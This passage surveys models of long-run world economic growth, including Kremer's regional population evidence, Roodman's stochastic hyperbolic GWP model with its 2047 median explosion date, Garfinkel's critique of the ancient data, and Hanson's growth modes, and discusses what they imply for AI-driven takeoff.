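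It is hard to show from a single world history that population caused the acceleration, because much else changed too. Kremer found something closer to an experiment. Around 10,000 BCE the ice caps melted, the sea covered the land bridges, and five regions lost almost all contact with each other. If ideas come from people and the regions began with similar technology, the region with the most people should have had the most advanced technology by 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

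No one knows how many people each region had at the start. Kremer assumed that all the regions started with the same population density, so he ranked them by land area. The last column gives the densities his equation produces once he sets its pace to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Calculated people per km² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
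| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | none | 0 | not given |

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and a way to make fire. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions and 1 in 120 for all five.

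The ranking is striking, but the numbers behind it fit badly. The calculated density for the Americas is about a sixth of the estimated density. To match the Old World, Kremer needed population to affect growth about six times as strongly as it did in his long-run comparison. With an effect that strong, the Old World would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, compared with about 0.25% for the world in his own table, and its population would have become infinite in the 1570s. He listed possible reasons for the poor fit, including too low an estimate for 10,000 BCE, differences in the quality of land, and the decision to count sub-Saharan Africa as part of the Old World when the two were barely connected. With a larger starting population and Africa counted separately, the calculated figure for the Americas rises to about 0.2.

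A larger landmass also has advantages besides a larger population. It is likely to have more wild plants and animals that people can domesticate, and a head start in farming would raise both technology and population. The Old World's lead over the Americas and Australia would look much the same if it came from wheat, cattle and horses rather than from population. Odds of 1 in 24 more or less rule out luck, but they don't show whether the cause was population or something else that comes with more land.

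Tasmania is harder to explain that way. Its people lacked things that mainland Australians had and that can be made without livestock or crops. Archaeological evidence shows that they once made bone tools and then lost the skill. If keeping and improving technology takes many people, a small, isolated population would be expected to lose skills like this. Tasmania therefore supports the direction of Kremer's effect, but one island isn't enough evidence that growth rises in proportion to population, which is the claim that produces an explosion date.

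## How does Roodman's model add chance to the growth curve, and what did it find?

The hyperbolic equation has no randomness, so s, B and a starting size determine the size of the economy in every later year and the explosion date. History includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added a random term to the equation and fitted the result to estimates of GWP since 10,000 BCE. In his preferred version, B is 0.55 and the median explosion date is 2047. He dated the paper June 2020, but it reached the research archive arXiv only in May 2026, with data that still end in 2019.

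### Why add chance?

Shocks have lasting effects when growth depends on size. The economy from the previous section starts at size 1, grows at first by 1% a year and, with B at 1, explodes after 100 years. If a plague destroys a third of it at the outset, growth drops to 0.67% a year and the explosion comes after 150 years instead. Fitting a smooth curve to the data misses this because it treats the Black Death or the fall of Rome as a temporary departure from a fixed path.

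Kremer had partly avoided the problem by predicting growth in each period from the population at its start. Roodman objected that such a regression contradicts itself. If it holds for five-year periods, a shock in the first five years changes growth in the next five, so growth over the whole decade no longer has the form the regression assumes for a ten-year period. This inconsistency is hard to ignore with the GWP record, because its first two figures are 5,000 years apart and its last two only nine.

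To compare his method with Kremer's, Roodman simulated histories with a known B of 0.552 and tried to recover that number from each. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.05 with Roodman's. He acknowledged that the test somewhat favored his method, because he had generated the histories from his own model. But the gap indicates how imprecise the older estimates of B may have been.

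Roodman wrote in his blog post that he also hoped chance would soften the paradox of infinity. A random model can allow explosion without making it certain, and the data might have implied a moderate probability of it.

### The random equation and its solution

Roodman borrowed his approach from finance, where economists model prices that jitter continuously. His equation for GWP, written Y, is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

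Here dY is the change in GWP over a very short time dt. The term s·Y^(1+B) is the hyperbolic growth of the previous section. The term δ·Y adds a fixed percentage each year, or subtracts one if δ is negative, as it would be if knowledge and machines wear out. The remaining term adds chance through dW, a random push that is as likely to be down as up and is independent of every earlier push. Over t years these pushes add up to a total with variance t, and σ sets their strength.

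To solve the equation, he changed variables. In the smooth version the quantity y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year, and the explosion comes when it reaches zero. Roodman called that quantity X, so that Y = X^(−1/B). Rewritten for X, the random equation becomes

dX = (b·X + c) dt + √(2a·X) dW

with a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B+1)/2. The second part of c is a correction for the randomness, because equal pushes up and down in Y do not cancel exactly in X.

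The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and it later entered finance as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model. Most random equations have no exact solution, but this one has a formula that gives the probability of every value X could reach after any length of time. For each GWP figure, Roodman calculated how probable the next one was, given the time between them. He then searched for the parameter values that made the whole record most probable.

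In his preferred estimates, with GWP in billions of dollars, X was about 0.00206 in 2019 and now falls by about 0.0000724 a year on average. At that rate, X would reach zero about 28 years after 2019, in 2047.

The mathematics does not determine what happens when X hits zero and GWP becomes infinite. X might bounce back, in which case no explosion lasts, or it might stay at zero permanently. Roodman tried both versions, and the one in which X stays at zero fitted better in all four of his samples.

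### Twelve thousand years of GWP

No one recorded world output before modern times, so Roodman multiplied estimates of population by estimates of average income. His population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. From 1500 on he used figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and for recent years he used United Nations figures. Published estimates of past population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because researchers often copied or adjusted one another's figures.

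For income, Roodman followed Maddison in treating $400 a year, in 1990 dollars, as bare subsistence, and he used that figure for 10,000 BCE and all earlier dates. He used Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 onwards. For the dates in between, he assumed that income moved in step with population.

The ancient part of the series therefore reflects population growth almost entirely. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, population rises 42-fold, from 4 million to 168 million, while income rises by 17%, from $400 to $467. The method can also get the direction of income changes wrong. Historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death because fewer people shared the same land, but in Roodman's series average world income falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

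Roodman gave the early figures less weight because of their poor quality, which later critics emphasized. He based the weights on a database that climate researchers use, in which the uncertainty of population estimates is 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700 and 1% for 2000. The oldest observations count about a third as much as the newest.

Roodman didn't use DeLong's GWP series, which Kokotajlo used for his test of past takeoffs, because he disagreed with two of its steps. DeLong had inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using a relationship he found in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when people were escaping Malthusian conditions. He had also quadrupled growth between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman replied that goods had improved before 1800 too, by an amount nobody can measure.

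### Four samples, four dates

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series. Two start a million years ago and two in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, one version uses annual figures after 1950 and the other uses roughly one figure per decade. Standard errors are in brackets, and the last column gives the chance that a history starting from the first data point never explodes.

| Data start | After 1950 | B | Median explosion date, from 2019 | Chance of never exploding |
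| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million BCE | annual | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) | 98% |
| 1 million BCE | by decade | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | annual | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | by decade | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | about 1 in 6 billion |

He mildly preferred the last row. Language probably appeared 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and let ideas spread much faster, so a single equation may not fit the periods before and after. Annual data create a different problem by pulling the estimate of B down. World output dips in a recession and then rebounds, so growth tends to be fast after a low year and slow after a high one. Over short periods, growth therefore seems to fall as output rises.

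The choice of sample moves the median explosion date by 32 years, far more than its standard error of 8 years suggests. That standard error measures only how precisely the data determine the median. Even if the preferred estimates were exactly right, chance would still vary the date. By Roodman's formula, nine in ten histories starting from 2019 would explode between about 2039 and 2059.

The last column shows how the model treats the distant past. Because the estimates of δ are negative, an economy below a certain size tends to shrink and one above it tends to grow, though chance can push it across that threshold in either direction. In the first sample the threshold is about $77 million, while GWP a million years ago was $50 million. Most simulated histories therefore shrink, and only one of the 99 that Roodman plotted took off. One explanation he offered for why the real economy grew was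 that people can look back only from a history in which their ancestors survived. The other was that the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

In the preferred fit, the threshold is $69 million. GWP was already $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, and by 2019 it was about a million times the threshold. Starting from 2019, the chance that GWP never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, so growth to infinity remains almost certain in the model even with the random term. This probability assumes that the equation is correct.

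Roodman tested hyperbolic growth only against growth at a constant average rate, and the test decisively rejected the constant rate. He did not test equations like Lee's, in which growth accelerates forever without an explosion date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI that improves itself, describes the range of such equations as narrow. Even so, Roodman's test is stronger evidence for acceleration than for an explosion date.

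### How well does the model fit?

The median date changes little even with large errors in the ancient figures. When Roodman divided every observation by a factor that ran from 2.7 for the oldest to 1.01 for the newest, B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. When he multiplied by the same factors, B was 0.62 and the median date was 2043. These tests check for errors that all run in the same direction, but not whether the rise in growth between 5000 BCE and 1500 was real or steady.

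Switching to DeLong's series made more difference. That series ends in 2000, so Roodman cut his own off there too for the comparison. With DeLong's data, B fell from 0.60 to 0.52, yet the median explosion date moved from 2031 to 2022, perhaps because DeLong's adjustment makes recent growth faster. That date has passed without an explosion. Roodman's own date also depends on where the data end, since extending his series from 2000 to 2019 moved it from 2031 to 2047.

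To test the fit more formally, Roodman calculated each observation's percentile in the distribution the model predicted for it. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 and would be independent of one another. Both samples with annual data failed the evenness test. The two with decade-by-decade data passed, though he suspected this was only because they had too few observations. All four failed the independence test.

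In a stricter test, Roodman predicted each point using only earlier data. For example, he fitted the model to the record up to 1700 and simulated many paths from then to 1820. Actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of those paths. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile of their predictions, although by then the fit included the early industrial revolution. If the model were right, the chance of three given observations all being that high would be about one in a thousand. Observations since 1960 are at low percentiles instead, a slowdown that the model does not explain.

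Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past, which bears on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a series of steps. On his graph, whose axes are scaled so that a hyperbolic curve becomes a straight line, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle ripples. But the test suggests that the industrial revolution was too large a ripple to be chance, which gives some support to the economists who see it as a change in how the economy worked.

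He also reported that actual GWP stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. This is less impressive than it sounds because he had fitted the model to the same series and the simulated histories spread very widely. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others have not exploded by 5000 CE.

The random term is probably too large for modern times. Roodman chose how its strength rises with GWP to make the equation solvable, and he warned that this choice could misstate how much chance there was. With his preferred estimates, the standard deviation of growth in a single year is about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE but about 10 points in 2019. In his own data, world growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. Averaged over a decade, the modelled noise is still about 3 points a year, so growth can run 2 points below the curve for ten years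 without being unusual under the model. If the noise had matched the record, the recent slowdown would have looked more surprising in the tests.

The same model fits other series worse. For population alone, it gives a B of 0.56 and puts the explosion in 2175, because population growth has slowed sharply. For GWP per person, B is 1.70 and the date is 2028. For income in France, which Roodman used as a stand-in for frontier GDP per person because its records are long, B is 0.95 and the date is 2065. But for both income series, the model's median history starting in 10,000 BCE explodes before 6600 BCE. The evidence against constant growth is also much weaker for France than for GWP. Roodman had expected problems with income per person, because in his equation a quantity invests in itself, and income per person does not.

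### The preferred curve worked by hand

By the formula in the previous section, the growth rate is 1/(B·τ), where τ is the number of years left before the explosion. Roodman's preferred fit has B at 0.552 and the explosion in 2047, 28 years after 2019, so growth in 2019 should have been about 6.5%. In his data it was 2.9%. If growth really was at 2.9% and B is right, the same formula puts the explosion about 62 years away, around 2081. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth first jumping back up to the curve, and without that jump the explosion comes more than thirty years later.

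Each doubling takes 2^(−0.552), or about 0.68, times as long as the one before. The curve from 2019 runs as follows.

| Doubling starts | Growth rate at the start | Years to double |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 6.5% | 8.9 |
| 2028 | 9.5% | 6.1 |
| 2034 | 14% | 4.1 |
| 2038 | 20% | 2.8 |
| 2041 | 30% | 1.9 |
| 2043 | 44% | 1.3 |
| 2044 | 64% | 0.9 |

The table shows the growth rate at a single moment. The rate rises during each doubling, so doubling takes fewer years than it would at a steady rate. In about 2038 the curve enters the range Cotra used to define transformative AI, and in about 2041 it reaches Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

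This is a slow takeoff under Christiano's definition, because output doubles over the four years from about mid-2034 to mid-2038, more than five years before the first one-year doubling begins in late 2043. People living through it might not call it slow, since the formula reaches infinity less than nine years after the four-year doubling ends.

Any hyperbolic curve with B below 2 passes the same test. If r is 2^(−B), a doubling that starts with τ years left takes τ·(1 − r) years, as before. A four-year doubling therefore starts with 4/(1 − r) years left and ends with 4r/(1 − r) years left. The first one-year doubling starts with 1/(1 − r) years left. The four-year doubling finishes before then if 4r is greater than 1, which means r is above 1/4 and B is below 2.

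Every estimate of B that Roodman reports is below 2, as are Kremer's for population. So if AI only returned the world to its old growth curve, any of these estimates would imply a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. This does not settle Christiano's argument with Yudkowsky, who expects AI to break with the curve. Roodman's model does not represent such a break, because its random pushes change output continuously, without jumps.

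### Several inputs at once

A single equation for GWP leaves out how people, machines and ideas combine, so Roodman also studied economies with several inputs, without the random term. In the standard model of economic growth, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan built in the 1950s, output depends on labour, capital and technology, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates that output does not affect. If capital grows faster than the other inputs, each new machine adds less output, there is less to invest relative to the stock of machines, and capital growth slows until it keeps pace with them. Growth settles at a steady rate because the model assumes that labour and technology grow steadily.

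Roodman let every input depend on output. In his worked example,

Y = A · K^0.3 · P^0.3 · H^0.3

where A is technology, K capital, P population and H human capital. Natural resources are fixed, so they drop out of the formula. Each year the economy invests part of its output in each input, for example 25% in capital and 2.5% in research, and each input loses a little to wear, death or forgetting.

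As in Roodman's toy economy, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, so growth speeds up. Here output rises by a factor of about 3.7 instead of 4, because natural resources stay fixed while the other inputs double. If losses from wear and death exceed investment, the inputs shrink and output falls. If investment exactly offsets those losses, output stays constant, but any small disturbance tips the economy into growth or decline. Growth at a constant positive rate is in general impossible.

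In two of Roodman's simulations, a small difference in starting values determines whether the economy explodes or decays. Both start with population at 1. In one, the other inputs start at 0.03117, and the economy barely grows for a long time before exploding around 1800. In the other, they start at 0.03107, about a third of one percent lower, and the economy decays permanently. Roodman chose the first number to get a date around 1800, so the date is not evidence for the model. But the example shows that one set of rules can produce thousands of years of near-stagnation followed by a sudden rise.

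Roodman's model allows for ideas getting harder to find. It does this with an exponent φ, which sets how the return to research spending changes as technology advances. At zero, each unit of spending adds the same amount to technology however advanced it is, and below zero it adds less as technology advances. In his example, growth remains explosive as long as φ is above −9. Roodman adapted a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to estimate that φ was about −3 for the United States between 1930 and 2015. Research can therefore become much less productive without preventing explosive growth, because a richer economy spends more on research and also raises more people.

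That conclusion depends heavily on how population responds to output. If population grows independently of output, the same example meets the condition only if φ is above about −1.6, so −3 is too low. Rich countries have been closer to this case since their birth rates fell. Roodman's example allows technology to reduce births, but only weakly, and he admitted that the size of the effect was arbitrary.

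Roodman also used the model to interpret his estimate of B. As an economy with several inputs nears an explosion, all its growing inputs explode at the same moment, and each comes to follow a one-variable equation like the one he had fitted to GWP. Under some simplifying assumptions, φ is about 2B − 1/(2B), and his preferred estimate of B gives a φ of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18. On this reading, ideas have not clearly become harder to find over twelve thousand years, though they may have since 1930.

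In a final simulation, Roodman let natural resources run down. They start out plentiful and renew by 0.1% a year, while economic activity uses them up. At first the renewal helps, and the take-off comes about a thousand years sooner. But the growing economy then consumes resources faster than they recover, and both the stock and output fall to zero. The people in this simulation never change their behaviour, which Roodman thought was unrealistic. He used it to show that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without ending in infinity, so the infinities alone are not a reason to reject the whole family of models.

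### What Roodman made of the infinities

Roodman did not expect infinite output in 2047. He followed the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had written that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, when a model predicts an infinity, it no longer suits the conditions, because something it left out has begun to matter.

Roodman suggested what the equations might be missing. They treat innovation as instant and continuous, while real inventions take time to spread. Accounting for that delay would prevent infinite output, but output could still become enormous. The equations also hold investment rates fixed, though people would surely change how much they invest if the economy doubled every year. And they leave out energy, which the Earth receives from the sun and its own interior at a limited rate.

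Roodman's main conclusion was that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable, and a push in either direction tends to build on itself. He took the model's infinities as a sign that world output could one day spike, collapse or do some of both. He thought AI was the most plausible cause of another explosion if the old pattern continued, but that judgement came from outside the model.

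Roodman called his model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen, but played this down by joking that this and a dollar would buy an apple. Dylan Matthews, who covered the paper in a newsletter for the news site Vox, wrote that it left him thinking of history as a beautiful mystery. Matthews also told readers that the trend implied near-infinite growth over the next few thousand years, a much longer timescale than the model's projection of 2047.

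A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where someone had reposted the newsletter, argued that Kremer had already explained the acceleration and adjusted his model for falling birth rates, and that Roodman had only fixed a small inconsistency in how to estimate it. The criticism is fair about the explosion date, which comes from the hyperbolic term and which a random term was unlikely to remove. But it undervalues Roodman's tests, which require a model that predicts how much variation to expect. The tests measured how poorly a single curve accounts for both the industrial revolution and the decades after 1960.

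## Is the record of ancient output good enough to show steady acceleration?

The record shows that growth rose a great deal between about 1500 and 1900, but not whether it had already been rising for thousands of years. The idea that AI might restart an old acceleration depends partly on whether there was one. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who commented on Roodman's paper and later reviewed a draft of Davidson's report, raised this objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), less than three months after Roodman published his model. He found very little support for a long acceleration and thought that nobody knows much about growth before modern times.

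### Several datasets, one atlas

Income hardly changes before 1500 in Roodman's series, so any acceleration in early output is an acceleration in population, and most of the population estimates come from the 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), on the website for William MacAskill's book What We Owe the Future, traces how other long series borrowed from the atlas. Kremer used it up to 1920, when his United Nations figures begin. Maddison made some estimates of his own, but he filled gaps from the atlas and drew heavily on it for every date before 1500. DeLong reused Kremer's population figures. Because these series share a source, their similar shape is weak evidence that the shape is right.

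The atlas is based on little evidence for the earliest dates. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book.

Guinnane (2023) calls statistical results that rest on the atlas unreliable. One reason is that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy, so using their figures to test whether population and output grow together partly tests what they believed in 1978. Another is that rounding errors need not cancel out over many observations, as random errors tend to. If a population grows evenly from 4 to 5 million over several centuries and an atlas rounds to the nearest million, the entry stays at 4 million for a long time and then jumps to 5 million. Growth rates calculated from those entries would show a long stagnation and a sudden burst that never happened.

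Early income is no easier to measure, because the result depends on which goods one counts. The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting under Garfinkel's post, pointed to a comparison by Gregory Clark. Workers did not pass medieval living standards until the nineteenth century if one counts the goods a farm labourer of the time bought, but living standards rose steadily from about 1500 if one counts the goods a middle-class American buys today.

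### Garfinkel's test of the population figures

Garfinkel tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which holds that from at least the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of total output tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. In Roodman's notation, this means the scale effect B is 1. The rival hypothesis is that the rise in growth around the industrial revolution was a single event and not part of a long trend.

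He fitted the hyperbolic equation to population figures starting in 10,000 BCE and extended the data one date at a time. B was significantly below 1, and it did not become significantly greater than 0 until about 1750. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5, so someone with these figures in 1700 would have had no statistical reason to prefer acceleration to a constant growth rate.

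The early observations cover much longer periods than the later ones, so Garfinkel also weighted each by its length. B was then significantly above 0 for most of the record, mainly because of the interval between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, B was again indistinguishable from 0 until around the industrial revolution. In a separate comparison using figures from 5000 BCE to a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution, an exponential curve fitted better than a hyperbola with B at 1.

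Adding the last few centuries does make B clearly positive, and Kremer's result relied on the full record. Garfinkel objects that a single jump in the growth rate would produce the same result. If population did not grow at all until 1700 and then grew by 2% a year, a regression on the whole period would give a positive B, even though growth never accelerated before or after 1700.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Any B above 0 gives an explosion date, and Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 would fail a test of B = 1. Garfinkel accepted this and said that, with perfect data, a hyperbolic trend before 1700 would need a B not significantly below 0.5. Garfinkel's interval ends at about 0.5, so his regressions neither establish Roodman's curve nor clearly rule it out.

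Roodman also complained that Garfinkel never specified what random variation to expect around a curve. Unless that is specified, any curve can be said to fit, because there is no way to check whether its errors look like chance. For example, if a curve predicts no growth after 1950 and population keeps rising, the errors after 1950 will all be in the same direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Kremer had made checks of this kind. Garfinkel agreed with this criticism too, and said the regressions had little effect on his views because he trusted the figures so little. Roodman conceded that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than informal argument.

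Garfinkel also looked at newer evidence that doesn't depend on the atlas. Archaeologists count radiocarbon-dated human remains, charcoal and other deposits, and use the number from each period as a rough guide to its population. They correct for older deposits being more likely to have disappeared. Most of the graphs Garfinkel examined show a large, short burst of population growth in each region, which the researchers often attribute to the start of intensive farming. In many regions, population then stayed flat or fell. Over the few thousand years around a burst, growth was comparable to the usual estimates for the year 1 to 1500. If these figures are right, growth did not rise smoothly over that stretch of history.

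This evidence is suggestive at best. Garfinkel worked from published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own. Christiano replied that he doubted radiocarbon counts can track population when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. He added that the supposed turning points fall at different times in different series, and that smoothly accelerating models with random shocks often produce histories like this. Roodman was more impressed. He called the radiocarbon research his favourite part of Garfinkel's document and found it quite plausible that growth had accelerated in episodes.

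### The population of the world in the year 1

Much of the apparent acceleration before 1500 depends on the population estimate for the year 1. In Roodman's series, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in the year 1. By Kremer's regional figures, it was about 421 million in 1500. The table shows how long population took to double before and after the year 1, and how those doubling times change if the population in that year was higher than 168 million.

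| Population in the year 1 | Years to double, 10,000 BCE to year 1 | Years to double, year 1 to 1500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 1,850 | 1,130 |
| 229 million | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| 252 million | 1,670 | 2,020 |

With Roodman's figure, the growth rate rises by more than half from the first period to the second. If the true population was 36% higher, growth was the same in both periods, and if it was 50% higher, growth slowed. The database Roodman used for his weights gives an uncertainty of 75% for the year 1, so all three rows are well within it. A lower figure would make the acceleration larger. Roodman's tests with errors in one direction left his explosion date almost unchanged, but they shifted all the early figures together. Here only the middle figure changes.

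Christiano accepted that errors of this size were likely and that they remove most of the evidence for acceleration between 10,000 BCE and 1500. He was less concerned by this than Garfinkel because other evidence remained. He gave roughly equal weight to the periods before 10,000 BCE, from 10,000 BCE to 1500, and since 1500. In his view, only the last has decent data, and growth plainly accelerated in it.

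Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed about which figures to use largely because they were asking different questions. Garfinkel wanted to know what had caused the industrial revolution. Kremer's theory, that more people produce more ideas, predicts that growth was already speeding up before then, while rival theories do not. Everyone agrees that growth rose afterwards, so only the early data can be used to choose between the theories. Christiano wanted to know whether growth is likely to accelerate again, and that question gives no reason to exclude the best data. Christiano's question is the relevant one for Open Philanthropy's purpose, but its answer depends partly on Garfinkel's, because growth is more likely to accelerate again if the cause of the earlier acceleration still exists.

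### One slow step

Garfinkel leaned towards what he called a phase transition, in which a constraint on growth disappeared or a new feedback loop started, and a slow-growing economy became a fast-growing one over a few centuries. He thought this at least as plausible as a noisy hyperbolic trend, mostly for reasons from economic history rather than the population figures.

One reason for doubt is that the industrial revolution happened in Britain and nearby countries, while China, with something like thirty times Britain's population, made negligible technical progress in the same period. If growth depended mainly on how many people were having ideas, the revolution would more likely have started in China. Countries today also grow at very different rates for reasons unrelated to size. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history,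 so institutions can hold growth down for decades. Barriers of some kind may have held it down everywhere before 1700.

Energy may have been one of those barriers. Before fossil fuels, nearly all the energy for making or moving things came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned. Water and wind power had to be used on the spot, because no one could store or transmit it. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and that cheap coal made them worth running. In his account, growth based on trade then turned into growth based on invention, and it spread.

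Garfinkel also doubted that new ideas drove much of the earlier growth. He recalled a history of China that attributes much of the country's growth between 200 and 1800 to new crops, newly farmed land and better markets. The surge in Europe and China after 1500 came partly from American crops such as maize and potatoes, which grow on land unsuited to wheat or rice. These crops could be introduced only once, so some of the acceleration after 1500 may have little to do with population or research.

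Roodman answered that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, since both affect how much a society can produce from given resources. More people may also mean more societies trying different arrangements, which others can copy. Christiano thought that a few centuries' difference between Europe and China could have arisen by chance, and that China would probably have industrialised not long after. Garfinkel disagreed, citing estimates that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840 and that income per person fell by about a quarter. This evidence fits poorly with Kremer's theory as an account of where the industrial revolution happened. It is less of a problem for Roodman's curve, which covers the whole world and allows for shocks lasting centuries.

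### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson had turned the step view into a formula two decades earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, described two million years of world output as a sum of terms of the form

c·2^(t/D)

Each term is one "mode" of growth, t is time, D is the mode's doubling time and c sets its initial size. Each mode grows at a constant rate, but total growth rises because a faster mode starts very small and eventually overtakes the slower ones. Suppose a new mode makes up a thousandth of an economy that otherwise hardly grows, and doubles every 15 years. After 75 years it adds less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. After 150 years it is as large as the rest of the economy.

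In a second version, Hanson used three modes and let each transition be sharp or gradual. He combined an old mode x with a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is a simple sum. A higher a makes the transition more abrupt, and a value near 0 makes it very slow. He estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggested that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry improved each other.

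| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four modes | Became the largest | Doubling time, three blended modes | Became the largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | not used | not used |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error was 1.8% for the sum of four modes and 1.7% for the blend, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But each of Hanson's versions has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three, so we should expect his to fit more closely. Christiano made the same objection to step models in general. The unnamed mode is also a warning sign, because Hanson could not say what it represented and needed it because growth after 1700 rose too gradually for three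 simple modes.

The data behind the hunting mode are especially poor. Hanson replaced older guesses with genetic estimates of population, including one of about ten thousand people two million years ago. A commenter under Garfinkel's post explained that such studies estimate "effective" population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can fall while the number of people rises. Garfinkel, who had hoped to use such studies himself, agreed that they are probably of little use for estimating total population.

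Roodman objected on theoretical grounds that the formula, read literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were present two million years ago and took different lengths of time to become visible. It makes growth depend on the date rather than on the state of the economy. One way around this, which Hanson had suggested, was that a new growth mode might be impossible until the economy reached a certain size, or that a larger economy might make more attempts to find one.

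Hanson projected the next mode by assuming that it would resemble the earlier ones in how much faster it grew and how long it took to arrive. In the four-mode version, the next doubling time is about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past change is used as the model. In the blended version, which he preferred, it is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson (2000), a later version of the paper, put the doubling time in days and said the evidence only "weakly" suggested such a mode might appear within the next century.

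The blended version's growth forecast has since proved too high. Its formula sets growth at the midpoint of a transition to the average of the two modes' growth rates. It placed that midpoint in 2020, so growth around then should have been above 5% a year and still rising. Growth in those years was typically about 3%, except in 2020, when the pandemic shrank world output. Hanson used DeLong's output series, which adjusts modern growth upward to account for better goods, but that explains only part of the gap.

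### What a step does to the forecast

If growth follows a hyperbolic curve, we can calculate an explosion date from B and today's growth rate. But on the step view, growth stays roughly constant between steps, so we can't use today's rate to predict when the next step will come. In Hanson's four-mode version, the industrial mode ends in 1963, 2032 or 2066 if it lasts through as many doublings of output as one of the three modes before it. It ends in 2162 if it lasts through as many doublings as the earlier growth of animal brains. In the blended version, the dates are 1976 and 1996, both long past.

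If growth accelerated in steps, the estimated chance of another step depends on whether time is counted in years or in doublings of GWP. Counting in years gives a chance of about 2% per century, from two steps in 10,000 years. Christiano would count in doublings, because he thinks acceleration tends to come within a small multiple of the current doubling time. On Roodman's figures, GWP doubled about 15.5 times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, which is about one step for every eight doublings. A century at 3% growth contains more than four doublings, so the chance of a step in that time is about 40%. This figure is rough, partly because one of the two steps falls at the very start of the count.

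The gap between 2% and 40% comes entirely from whether time is counted in years or in doublings of the economy, and the ancient data cannot show which is right. Counting in doublings makes sense if larger economies are more likely to discover a new growth mode, as Hanson suggested, but this is close to the scale effect that Garfinkel doubted. Counting in years implies that a century of modern research is no more likely to produce a breakthrough than a century of the Bronze Age, which also seems wrong.

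Garfinkel did not think the step view made further acceleration unlikely. He reasoned that a forecaster who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though he gave no date for it. Roodman thought it quite possible that all the episodes of acceleration were in the past, but he would not dismiss an explosion in growth, because even a small chance that growth follows his hyperbolic model greatly raises the odds of extreme outcomes. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky still thought the past data were a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, though he was far from confident.

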